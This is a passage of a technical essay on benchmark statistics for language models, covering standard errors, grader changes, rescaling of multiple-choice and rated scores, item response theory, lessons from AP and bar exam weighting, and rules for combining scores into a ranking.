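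When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for 164 programming problems. The gap between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if their scores are treated separately, 8 points if the questions are paired, and 2 to 4 points if each model also answers every question many times.

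Asking a model each question several times helps because it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang found that in paired comparisons this variation is typically larger than the variation between questions. But repeating a benchmark measures only the variation between attempts. A model could get the same score ten times and still do worse on a new set of equally good questions.

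Open tasks have another source of variation, because a grader may give the same answer a 3 and then a 4. Suppose that the variance of a rating is 0.40 from differences between tasks, 0.30 from differences between a model's answers and 0.10 from the grader's inconsistency. With 100 tasks, the options are:

| Design | Variance per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, graded once | 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.80 | ±0.18 |
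| One answer, graded four times | 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.025 = 0.725 | ±0.17 |
| Four answers, each graded once | 0.40 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.50 | ±0.14 |

The last two designs use the same number of grader calls, but grading new answers averages out both kinds of variation. Regrading makes sense mainly when answers take a lot of resources to produce.

### Questions that share a source

All these standard errors are calculated as if the questions were independent. When several questions come from one article or protocol, a single error in interpreting the source may cause a model to get all of them wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this by including the correlation between scores within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

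For groups of equal size, a useful approximation multiplies the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation within groups).

The astronomy questions that Cappello and colleagues generated come in groups of five. If the correlation within each group is 0.2, this widens the interval by a factor of √1.8 ≈ 1.34, from ±1.4 points to about ±1.8 for a model at 70%. *BenchBench-Protocol* has a similar structure, since its 149 tasks come from 96 protocols.

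The effect can be much larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from templates that generate many variants of one question. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when each problem had its own template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method similar to clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary. Qiu therefore estimates the correlation from earlier results on other questions and widens the interval accordingly. For the same reason, an expert sample should cover many tasks, not just many answers to a few of them.

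### When a grader changes or disappears

A company can update or withdraw a commercial grader at any time, and the scores from its replacement may not be comparable. Suppose the grader in the first example gives way to a stricter one with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

| | Old grader, raw | New grader, raw | Either grader, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
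| Weaker model | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The corrected scores agree, but anyone comparing the stronger model's uncorrected old and new scores would think that it had become worse. Finding the corrected scores requires no new expert marks because, as Fiedler notes, it is enough to run the new grader on the answers that experts have already marked. A benchmark team should therefore keep every model answer and expert mark, along with the grader's exact version, prompt and settings, which Arawjo also recommends publishing.

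Without expert marks, the team can have the new grader mark all the old answers, so every model has the same grader. This makes the scores comparable but doesn't show which grader was more accurate. Adding a fixed number of points to the old scores is a poor substitute, because changing the grader affects some models' scores more than others, as it did in *BenchBench-Protocol*. Zheng and colleagues expected pairwise comparisons to change less than absolute scores, but the team would have to check this.

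If nobody saved the old answers and the old grader is no longer available, the old scores can't be compared with new ones, so the safest course is to start a new table.

A provider may also change a model without changing its name. Running the grader on the expert-marked answers every few months would reveal a large shift in its grading. The expert-marked set needs new answers whenever stronger models are released.

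## Can the two scores be put on a common scale?

Correcting a grader's errors makes its ratings more accurate, but it doesn't make them comparable with multiple-choice scores. An average rating of 3.5 out of 5 is 70% of the maximum, but it isn't equivalent to answering 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly.

The two scores have different baselines. Guessing on four-option questions gives an accuracy of about 25%, while the worst possible answer on a scale from 1 to 5 gets a 1, or 20% of the maximum. Converting ratings to percentages by dividing by 5 would therefore give Llama 3 8B about 20% on SciKnowEval's physics summaries, even though its ratings there were close to the minimum.

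Accuracy measures how often a model succeeds, while an average rating also depends on how good each answer is. A model that gets a 3 on half its gel procedures and a 4 on the other half averages 3.5, as does a model that gets a 5 on five procedures out of eight and a 1 on the rest. If only a 5 means that the gel sets, the first model never succeeds and the second succeeds on five procedures out of eight.

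The steps on a rating scale may also be unequal. An answer might only have to be on the right subject to get a 2 instead of a 1, but have to be flawless to get a 5 instead of a 4. An average treats both steps as one point. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and SciKnowEval's grader rated summaries far higher than procedures, so a rating means little unless the reader knows the task.

### Rescaling two models' scores

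Suppose model A gets 82% on four-option questions and an average rating of 3.0 out of 5, while model B gets 76% and 3.4. The simplest way to combine the scores is to divide each by its maximum and take the average. A gets (0.82 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.71 and B gets (0.76 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.72, so B is ahead.

A second method also removes the floor:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (maximum − floor).

With a floor of 0.25, this rescaling is the correction for guessing, and it turns A's 82% into 0.76 and B's 76% into 0.68. If the evaluator corrects only the multiple-choice part, both models average 0.68. To treat the formats consistently, the evaluator also has to subtract the ratings' floor of 1, which turns A's 3.0 into 0.50 and B's 3.4 into 0.60. B then leads by 0.64 to 0.63.

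Standardising measures each score against the spread across all the models in the table:

standardised score = (score − average of all models) / standard deviation across models.

If the standard deviations are 4 percentage points for accuracy and 0.5 for ratings, A's 6-point lead equals 1.5 standard deviations and B's 0.4-point lead equals 0.8. Averaging the two standardized scores puts A ahead by (1.5 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.35 standard deviations.

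Each method sets an exchange rate between the two scores:

| Method | Result | Accuracy points equal to one rating point |
|---|---|---|
| Divide both by the maximum | B ahead, 0.72 to 0.71 | 20 |
| Subtract both floors | B ahead, 0.64 to 0.63 | 19 |
| Correct only multiple choice for guessing | Tie at 0.68 | 15 |
| Standardise | A ahead by 0.35 standard deviations | 8 |

A leads by 6 accuracy points and B leads by 0.4 rating points, so B wins whenever a rating point is worth more than 6 / 0.4 = 15 accuracy points. None of the rates in the table reflects how much a chemist would value either improvement.

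The floors are less certain than the formula suggests. A model that knows nothing about hydrogels might still earn a 2 by writing a fluent, generic procedure. An evaluator could estimate a more realistic floor by having the grader rate procedures written for unrelated requests. Models can also score below chance on multiple choice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond because it often failed to give its answer in the required form. Correcting for guessing turns that score into −13%, which mostly reflects formatting errors.

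The maximum score may need adjusting too. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers. Epoch AI therefore treats 57% as a perfect score there, so a model that scores 40% is given an adjusted score of 0.40 / 0.57 = 70%. Even small error rates can matter when two models are close. If 5% of the answer keys in the example were wrong, the highest legitimate accuracy would be 95%, a rating point would equal 14 accuracy points, and the tie in the third row would become a narrow win for A.

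Standardising avoids choosing floors and maximums, but it makes the result depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose the evaluator adds some weak models, and the standard deviations grow to 12 accuracy points and 0.6 rating points. A's lead is now 0.5 standard deviations and B's is 0.67, so B moves ahead even though neither model's answers have changed. Standardising also magnifies tiny differences when all the models score alike, as they did on SciKnowEval's crystal task.

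These formulas can't undo the effect of the grader's scale, since the same answers can get different rescaled scores when graded on different scales.

### Turning ratings into passes and failures

An evaluator could instead choose a pass mark, so that both scores become shares of successes. Suppose A and B each write 100 procedures and get these ratings:

| Rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
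| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 15 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the pass mark, because B scores consistently but never gets a 5. If the pass mark is 3, B passes 100% of the time and A 60%. If it is 4, A passes 45% of the time and B 40%, and if it is 5, A passes 15% of the time and B 0%.

Using a pass mark is reasonable if it corresponds to a practical result, for example if chemists have followed a sample of the procedures and found that those rated 4 or higher usually produce a gel. LifeSciBench's 70% threshold has no such support, and neither would a threshold on SciKnowEval's scale.

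Even a well-chosen pass mark discards information. If the underlying scores follow a normal distribution, splitting them at the median reduces their correlation with any other measure to about 80% of its original value. If only one answer in ten passes, it falls to about 58%.

A simulation by Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, also suggests how much information is lost by scoring answers only as right or wrong. They started with right-or-wrong results from 100 simulated models and estimated how difficult each question was and how well it separated strong models from weak ones. Adding 50 models for which they had the probability of a correct answer improved the estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong results. But they had designed the probabilities to be less noisy than right-or-wrong results, and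 a grader's ratings might not be.

### Estimating one ability from both formats

Item response theory takes a different approach. Educational testers developed it partly to compare students who had taken different exams. It assumes that each test-taker has an ability that nobody can observe directly, and it estimates that ability together with the difficulty of every question. Questions and other tasks are called items. For items marked right or wrong, the two-parameter model is

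probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. When ability is 1 unit above difficulty, the probability is 73% for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for one with a discrimination of 2.

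The two-parameter model has no floor for guessing. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a four-parameter version for AI benchmarks, which adds a guessing rate and an upper limit. These are similar to the floor and maximum in the rescaling formula, but are estimated separately for each item.

Ratings need a model with several levels. The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, has a separate threshold *b*ₖ for reaching each rating *k*:

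probability of a rating of *k* or higher = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*ₖ))).

The probability of exactly a 3 is the probability of at least a 3 minus the probability of at least a 4. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so some steps on the scale can be harder than others.

For example, suppose a procedure task has a discrimination of 1 and thresholds of −2, −0.5, 1.5 and 3 for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model with an ability of 0.5 has a 92% chance of at least a 2, 73% of at least a 3, 27% of at least a 4 and 8% of a 5. Its chance of exactly a 3 is therefore 73% − 27% = 46%, and its average rating is 1 + 0.92 + 0.73 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 3.0, the same as model A's. An average of 3.4, like model B's, requires an ability of 1.25.

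Now suppose that every multiple-choice question has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −0.5. Leaving guessing aside, and assuming that the ratings are spread out as the graded model predicts, the most likely abilities are:

| Evidence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice only | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| Ratings only | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 questions and 50 procedures | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 400 questions and 50 procedures | 0.92 | 0.76 |

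B comes out ahead with 100 questions and A with 400, although the averages are the same. In this example, each procedure carries 1.6 to 2 times as much information about ability as each question, but 400 questions still carry more in total than 50 procedures. Item response theory replaces a chosen exchange rate with one that depends on the number of items and their discriminations.

That is a sensible way to estimate a single ability. But if most items are multiple choice, the ability it estimates will mainly be skill at multiple choice. Procedures that test something else will then seem to discriminate poorly and get little weight, even if the designer included them for that purpose.

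### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It uses the two-parameter formula, with a benchmark's average score in place of the probability of a correct answer. The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI. Before fitting the index, Epoch AI rescales the scores to remove the effects of guessing and known errors.

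Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles:

| Capability index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same improvement in a model adds 20 points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. A percentage point can therefore represent a different amount of improvement on each benchmark, even when neither score comes from a rating.

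Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Whether that holds depends on the shape of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the index, also tested a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. Going from 90% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 55% on the straight line, but almost four times as much on the S-shaped curve. The data therefore show fairly well which models are stronger, but not how far apart they are.

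Most of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used report accuracies or success rates, but one, a creative-writing test, reports an average rubric score, so both kinds of score can be fitted together. However, Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. If a scientific evaluation entered ten multiple-choice subjects as separate benchmarks and all its procedures as one, it would mostly measure multiple-choice performance.

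### Testing for a single ability

All these estimates assume that one ability explains a model's results. One test is to predict each score from the estimated ability and look for patterns in the errors. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors had some pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

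Another test looks for independent patterns in the table of scores and compares their size with patterns in random data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest pattern was that stronger models did better across the board, which accounted for about half the variation. A second pattern, of borderline significance, separated models that were good at operating computers from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on it.

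A large general pattern in the scores doesn't prove that a single ability causes it. Epoch AI notes that developers may be working on many unrelated skills at once. Multiple-choice accuracy and procedure ratings could then rise together for years, until a developer concentrated on one of them. Comparing old models with new ones makes this problem worse because the newer models are better at almost everything.

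Researchers can also compare competing explanations directly. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested six structures on right-or-wrong answers from more than 4,000 models. They used each structure to predict held-back answers, then measured how often it gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. The structure with a single ability did so 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. Under every structure, some questions remained related in ways the abilities didn't explain, so they carry less independent information than item response theory assumes.

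The evidence is also mixed on whether a single ability accounts for performance across the subjects in MMLU. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that one ability may dominate because language models all learn by predicting internet text. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) suggests that one ability may not be enough, especially in quantitative subjects.

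These tests provide little evidence about whether open tasks need a separate ability, because they included few or no graded answers. The most direct check would be to estimate each model's ability separately for each format. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does something similar for subjects. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculates a model's capability from, say, the mathematics benchmarks alone.

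In the example with 400 questions and 50 procedures, model B's two estimates differ by 0.60, about twice the standard error of the difference. One gap of that size could be due to chance, but if many models had gaps that large, the evaluator should report two abilities.

### The same questions scored in two ways

Takayama and Shimizu's study of real models shows how much the scoring method can matter even within multiple choice. They combined two public collections of MMLU results, one recording the probability each model assigned to the correct option and the other recording only whether its answer was right. Of the 6,544 models, 22 appeared in both.

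These 22 models tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong results than from the probabilities they gave the correct options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% and each of the other three 20% gets full marks for choosing it, but only 0.40 when scored by probability. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into right-or-wrong answers by taking the most likely option, much of the average difference disappeared. The remaining differences varied by model and subject, perhaps because the two collections used different prompts.

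A constant difference between scoring methods matters little if every model takes every task, as in SciKnowEval, because the evaluator can give each task its own difficulty. It matters more when some models have only multiple-choice results and others have only ratings. The evaluator then can't tell whether a model scored higher because it is better or because its scoring method gives higher scores, unless enough models have both kinds of result.

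### Ratings and the graders behind them

Most work that applies item response theory to AI benchmarks uses right-or-wrong results. *JE-IRT* (2025) does too, but acknowledges that graded scores often suit free-form answers better. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any score between 0 and 1, including rescaled ratings from language-model graders, and tests it on summaries, translations and other written tasks. In eight of nine combinations of dataset and metric, the scores had less than half the random variation of right-or-wrong results with the same average.

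Their system used this extra information to choose the most informative tasks for each model. It needed only about 2% of the full evaluation to rank new models, and when it was confident about which of two models was better, it agreed with the full evaluation 99% of the time. It first needs full results from other models, and Balkır and colleagues estimate that it takes about 70 evaluations to make up for this initial work. The 99% figure only measures agreement with the full evaluation, so a grader that always scored bullet points higher would still pass this test.

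Other versions of the theory include the grader. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes, can add the grader's severity to the formula, so a rating depends on

ability − task difficulty − grader severity.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted the graded response model to graders' ratings. They made small changes to the grading prompt, such as typing errors and synonyms, and estimated separate thresholds for each version while treating the quality of the answers as fixed. This shows whether a change in the ratings comes from the prompt. They also note that one grader may use all five ratings while another effectively uses only three, so a 3 from one may not mean the same as a 3 from the other.

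*AGORA* (2026) uses the graded response model to combine several graders. On a five-point scale, the model needs five numbers to describe each grader, compared with 25 for a full table of how the grader rates answers at each level of quality. This makes the model more practical when the evaluator has few answers to learn from.

These methods need more than one grader to separate grader severity from task difficulty. With a single grader, as in SciKnowEval, low ratings could come from either a harsh grader or a hard task. If the grader is equally harsh to all the models, their ranking doesn't change, but if it favours one model's style, the formula will count that preference as ability.

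## What has educational testing learned from combining the two formats?

School and licensing examinations combined multiple-choice questions with written answers long before AI benchmarks did. Their examiners had the same problem as benchmark designers: multiple-choice questions give more consistent scores, but many people think written answers test more important skills.

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of American exam: Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test high-school students on university-level courses, and bar exams, which are used to decide who may practise law.

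### How much testing time each format needs

The multiple-choice part of the bar examination takes six hours. States add essays, which they write themselves or take from a national set, and many also use performance tests, in which candidates carry out a lawyer's task in 90 minutes. Case (2008), in *Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores*, used results from nine jurisdictions to estimate how reliable each part is:

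| Part | Reliability after three hours | Hours needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.81 | 6 |
| National essays | 0.67 | 13.5 |
| States' own essays | 0.63 | 16 |
| Performance tests | 0.46 | 33 |

The standard way to estimate the effect of lengthening a test is the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

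Two performance tests take three hours and together have a reliability of 0.46. Using 22 tests, which is 11 times as many, would raise the reliability to 11 × 0.46 / (1 + 10 × 0.46) = 0.90, but it would take 33 hours, which no state could ask of candidates.

Written parts are less reliable largely because they contain few tasks. A candidate who gets six essay questions may be lucky or unlucky with the topics, while a long multiple-choice test covers so many topics that luck mostly evens out.

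The gap was much larger in a study of AP exams by Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1994). They measured information, which in item response theory is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, so quadrupling the information halves the error. For a history student of middling ability, essays would take about 20 times as much exam time as multiple-choice questions to provide the same information. In chemistry, too, multiple choice was more efficient at every level of ability.

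Other exams show a smaller gap or none. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) describes a computerised school science test on which multiple choice gave at most twice as much information per minute. *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites* (Childs, Elgie and colleagues, 2004) analyses a mathematics test on which 23 extended written answers had a reliability of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for 23 multiple-choice questions. The written answers presumably took longer, so this result doesn't show that they are more efficient, but it does show that a written part with enough separate tasks can be reliable.

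Which format measures more precisely also depends on the test taker's ability. Schult and Sparfeldt used results from 119,413 children who took an international reading test. Multiple-choice questions measured average readers more precisely, while written answers were more precise for weak and strong readers. In a benchmark that compares only the strongest AI models, open tasks might therefore measure more precisely than their average reliability suggests.

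### Do the two formats test the same ability?

If both formats tested exactly the same ability, examiners could drop the less efficient one. To check whether they do, researchers usually correlate the scores from the two formats and correct for the random error in each.

Rodriguez (2003) combined many correlations between multiple-choice and written scores and found that they were close to 1 when both formats used the same stem, the part of a question that comes before the options. With different stems, the two parts differ in topic as well as format. A student who has revised acids but not batteries may do well on a multiple-choice part about acids and badly on a written part about batteries, even if the format makes no difference.

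But only some questions work in both formats. No multiple-choice question requires the same work as writing a full gel procedure, so a near-perfect correlation on shared stems is weak evidence about the open tasks that differ most from multiple choice.

Results from complete exams vary on whether multiple-choice and written sections measure the same proficiency. *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) found that they mostly do in AP computer science and chemistry. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* (Wang, Drasgow and Liu, 2016), which covers ten AP exams, still describes the general evidence on this question as equivocal.

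Case's figures for the bar examination suggest that how strongly multiple-choice and written scores correlate depends on the written task. After correction for random error, multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.78 with the national essays and 0.76 with the states' own essays, but only 0.58 with the performance tests. The performance tests are the written task closest to a lawyer's job and the hardest to measure reliably.

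### The reliability of a combined score

Kane and Case (2004), in *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores*, studied what happens when an examiner combines a more reliable score with a less reliable one. Suppose both scores are standardised, so that they have the same spread. Their weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, their reliabilities are *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the correlation between them is *r*₁₂. If the random errors in the two parts are unrelated, the reliability of the composite is

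1 − (*w*₁²(1 − *r*₁) + *w*₂²(1 − *r*₂)) / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*r*₁₂).

The top of the fraction is the variation due to error, and the bottom is all the variation in the composite.

Take a multiple-choice part with a reliability of 0.95 and a written part with 0.60, correlated at 0.70. With equal weights, the reliability is

1 − (0.05 + 0.40) / (1 + 1 + 1.40) = 0.87.

This composite is less reliable than multiple choice alone. Doubling the weight of multiple choice raises the composite's reliability to 0.92, which is still lower. The written part can make the composite more reliable than multiple choice alone only if its weight is very small, and then the gain is tiny.

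An examiner who adds a written part presumably wants to measure more than multiple choice does, though. Kane and Case therefore define a target composite, which combines the two abilities in the proportions that the examiner thinks right, and ask how well the observed composite estimates it. The last column of this table shows the correlation between the two in the example, for an examiner who values both abilities equally:

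| Weights (multiple choice : written) | Reliability | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Written only | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.868 | 0.931 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.923 | 0.957 |
| 5 : 1 | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| 11 : 1 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| Multiple choice only | 0.950 | 0.957 |

Even though the examiner values both abilities equally, weighting the two scores equally estimates the target poorly. The multiple-choice score alone does better, and the best weights are about 5 to 1 in its favor. This fits Kane and Case's general finding that increasing the weight on the more reliable score improves validity up to a point, then reduces it.

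This is because the two abilities are almost the same in this example. Random error lowers the correlation between the scores, and correcting for it raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.93. Multiple-choice scores have a correlation of 0.90 with true written ability, while the written scores have a correlation of only 0.77. In general, multiple choice measures written ability better whenever the correlation between the two scores (here 0.70) is higher than the reliability of the written part (here 0.60).

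In a February 2008 column in The Bar Examiner, Case compared this to measuring the productivity of lakes in Wisconsin. Measuring dozens of attributes directly would be expensive and prone to error, so researchers instead measure how fast a fish called the walleye grows. Its growth is closely related to the lake's productivity, and they can measure it well.

### When the written part is worth its cost

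All of this depends on the correlation between the two parts. If the parts in the example were just as reliable but had a correlation of only 0.40, because the written part tested something more distinct, equal weights would give a reliability of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for multiple choice alone. But the equally weighted composite would have a correlation of 0.91 with the target, compared with 0.85 for multiple choice alone. Dropping the written part would therefore make the scores more reliable but less valid.

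Childs and colleagues describe a similar objection by Rudner, who worried in 2001 that researchers who focus on reliability could neglect validity. In Rudner's example, the multiple-choice part is more reliable, but the written part is more closely related to the outcome the examiner wants to predict.

Schult and Sparfeldt compared about 7,600 German children's scores in each format of the reading test with their grades in German. Each format had a correlation of about 0.5 with the grades, and the two correlations differed by only 0.01. They also cite a 1994 study of how well AP scores predicted later university grades. Multiple choice was the better predictor in American history and biology, by 0.06 to 0.09, and had no advantage in European history or English language.

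These studies probably understate what written answers can add. During trials, test designers often remove questions that don't fit with the rest, which makes the two formats look more alike. Grades are also a limited standard of comparison because they partly reflect how well students do on other tests. None of these studies checked whether a student could do a job or run an experiment, which are the abilities a performance test is most likely to add information about.

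The effect of written questions on studying may be another reason to keep them. According to textbooks that Schult and Sparfeldt review, multiple-choice tests encourage students to remember and interpret other people's ideas, while written tests encourage them to organise and express their own. A reliability formula does not account for this benefit.

### How examiners set the weights

Wainer and Thissen (1993), in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores*, argued that each section should count according to its value to the goals of the test. Examiners usually weight sections by testing time, they wrote, which typically makes the total less reliable than it could be. An hour of essays and an hour of multiple-choice questions can provide very different amounts of information, although weighting by time is easy to defend to students. An examiner who wants to add up unadjusted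 marks can choose the length of each section to account for this difference, and Wainer and Thissen proposed two measures to help with that choice.

AP exams give multiple choice less weight than the most reliable scores would require. Powers (2022) reports that multiple choice contributes 50% to 60% of the points in AP Biology and AP World History. The weights with the least error would give it 80% or 90%. Adding written questions would often reduce error too, but the length of the exam limits their number. Giving writing about half the weight makes AP scores somewhat less consistent.

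The bar examination is similar. In 2008 most jurisdictions gave multiple choice a weight of 40% to 50%, and Case recommended at least 50% in a column that year. Her example assumes a reliability of 0.90 for multiple choice and 0.72 for the written section, with a correlation of 0.60 between them. Case wrote that weighting multiple choice at 50% gives the total a reliability of 0.90, the usual standard for important decisions, but the formula above gives 0.88 at that weight and 0.90 at 60%. In this example, reliability is highest when multiple choice has a weight of about 80%.

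Weighting for validity gives multiple choice a lower weight. With the same figures, multiple choice should get about 61% if the examiner values both abilities equally, and still about 51% if the examiner considers written ability twice as important. In the second case, written ability has two thirds of the weight in the target, but the written part has just under half the weight in the score, because it is less reliable and because multiple choice also provides some evidence about written ability.

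Before combining the parts, bar examiners put the written scores on the multiple-choice scale. Case also recommended a single pass-or-fail decision on the total. If candidates had to pass the written part separately, that part would need a reliability of 0.90 by itself, which would take at least 13.5 hours of testing. The disadvantage of a single decision is that a high multiple-choice score can make up for poor written work.

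The exact weights sometimes make little difference. Childs and colleagues studied a ninth-grade mathematics test in Ontario whose policy was to weight multiple-choice, short and extended answers 2:2:6. On one version of the test, totals with these weights correlated at 0.998 with the plain sum of the marks. The correlation was 0.996 with weights of 3:3:4 and 0.974 with 1:1:8. However, the average standard error rose from 6.14 points with 2:2:6 to 6.40 with 1:1:8 and 6.90 with 3:3:4. Childs and colleagues note that earlier research found weights matter most when a total has only a few, relatively independent parts. A benchmark with one multiple-choice score and one score for open tasks could meet both conditions.

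### What carries over to AI models

The formulas apply to any test-taker, so a benchmark that gives noisy ratings the same weight as a precise accuracy score can be less reliable than the accuracy score alone. But some of the advice examiners draw from the formulas depends on human circumstances.

The clearest difference between testing students and testing models is the time available. Examiners accept a short written part because students can't write for 33 hours, a constraint that doesn't apply to models. Raising the reliability of the written part in the example from 0.60 to 0.95 would take about 13 times as many tasks. Equal weights would then give a composite reliability of 0.97, so the written part wouldn't need a lower weight. The main limit is the experts' time. At the $830 per task that Sehwag and colleagues spent on *SciPredict*, going from 50 tasks to 650 would cost about $500,000.

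The small number of models makes the formulas harder to use. Educational researchers estimate correlations from thousands of students, while SciKnowEval's 2024 ranking had 26 models. If those models were a random sample, an observed correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.86. If the written scores have a reliability of 0.60, that interval is too wide to show whether multiple choice is the better measure of written ability. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so 26 models provide less evidence than 26 unrelated students.

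Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. In the written part of the example, 60% of the variance comes from true differences in ability and 40% from error. With the same tasks and grader, adding much weaker models could double the spread of true ability, which would quadruple its variance and raise reliability to 2.4 / 2.8 = 0.86. Keeping only models of similar strength could halve the spread and lower reliability to 0.15 / 0.55 = 0.27. An exam board tests a broadly similar group of students each year, so it can reuse its reliability estimates more safely than a benchmark team can.

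The high correlations in school exams may not hold for models either. Students usually prepare for both formats by studying the same material, but a developer can train a model heavily on multiple-choice questions, which could raise its accuracy without improving its procedures. Accuracy could then stop being a useful guide to the quality of those procedures. Chandak and colleagues found that some models' ranks changed considerably when the models had to answer the same questions without options, so multiple choice is already an imperfect substitute for open-ended questions.

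Shared grading errors are probably the most serious difference. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that errors on different tasks are independent, but a single grader's formatting bias affects every rating. Suppose that 60% of the variation in the ratings is true ability, 10% is this bias and 30% is random error. An evaluator who compares the models' scores on two halves of the tasks would find a reliability of 0.70, because the bias is as consistent across tasks as ability is. With 13 times as many tasks, the random error almost disappears and the apparent reliability rises to 0.97, but only 83% of the variation is true ability. An evaluator who weighted the two parts by their apparent reliability would then give the written part too much weight, and would need expert marks to detect the problem.

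## How should the scores be combined, if at all?

An exam board has to combine its scores, because each candidate either passes or fails. A benchmark team can choose whether to, but if it does, its choice of rule may decide which model comes first. Suppose a team has put all its scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and two models get these results:

| Task | Format | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
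| Biology questions | Multiple choice | 500 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Chemistry questions | Multiple choice | 300 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Materials questions | Multiple choice | 100 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Procedures | Open | 60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Material proposals | Open | 40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

A averages 0.80 on the multiple-choice tasks and 0.40 on the open ones. B averages 0.76 and 0.45. Seven common rules split almost evenly between them:

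| Rule | Formula | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all items | Total points / total items | 0.778 | 0.751 | A |
| Average the tasks | Sum of task scores / number of tasks | 0.640 | 0.636 | A |
| Average the formats | (Multiple choice + open) / 2 | 0.600 | 0.605 | B |
| Geometric mean | √(multiple choice × open) | 0.566 | 0.585 | B |
| Average rank | Sum of ranks / number of tasks | 1.4 | 1.6 | A |
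| Win rate | Comparisons won / comparisons made | 60% | 40% | A |
| Minimum standard | At least 0.70 on multiple choice and 0.45 on open tasks | Fails | Passes | B |

### What each rule rewards

Pooling gives each task a weight equal to its share of the items. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, so benchmarks tend to have a lot of them, and here they get 90% of the weight. In the 2024 version of SciKnowEval, one set of biology questions would determine 21% of a pooled score. Pooling makes sense if the items are a fair sample of the work the team cares about, which is rarely true of a benchmark that mixes formats.

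Averaging the five task scores gives multiple choice 60% of the weight, because three of the tasks use it. If the team split biology into two tasks, that would rise to 67%, even with the same questions.

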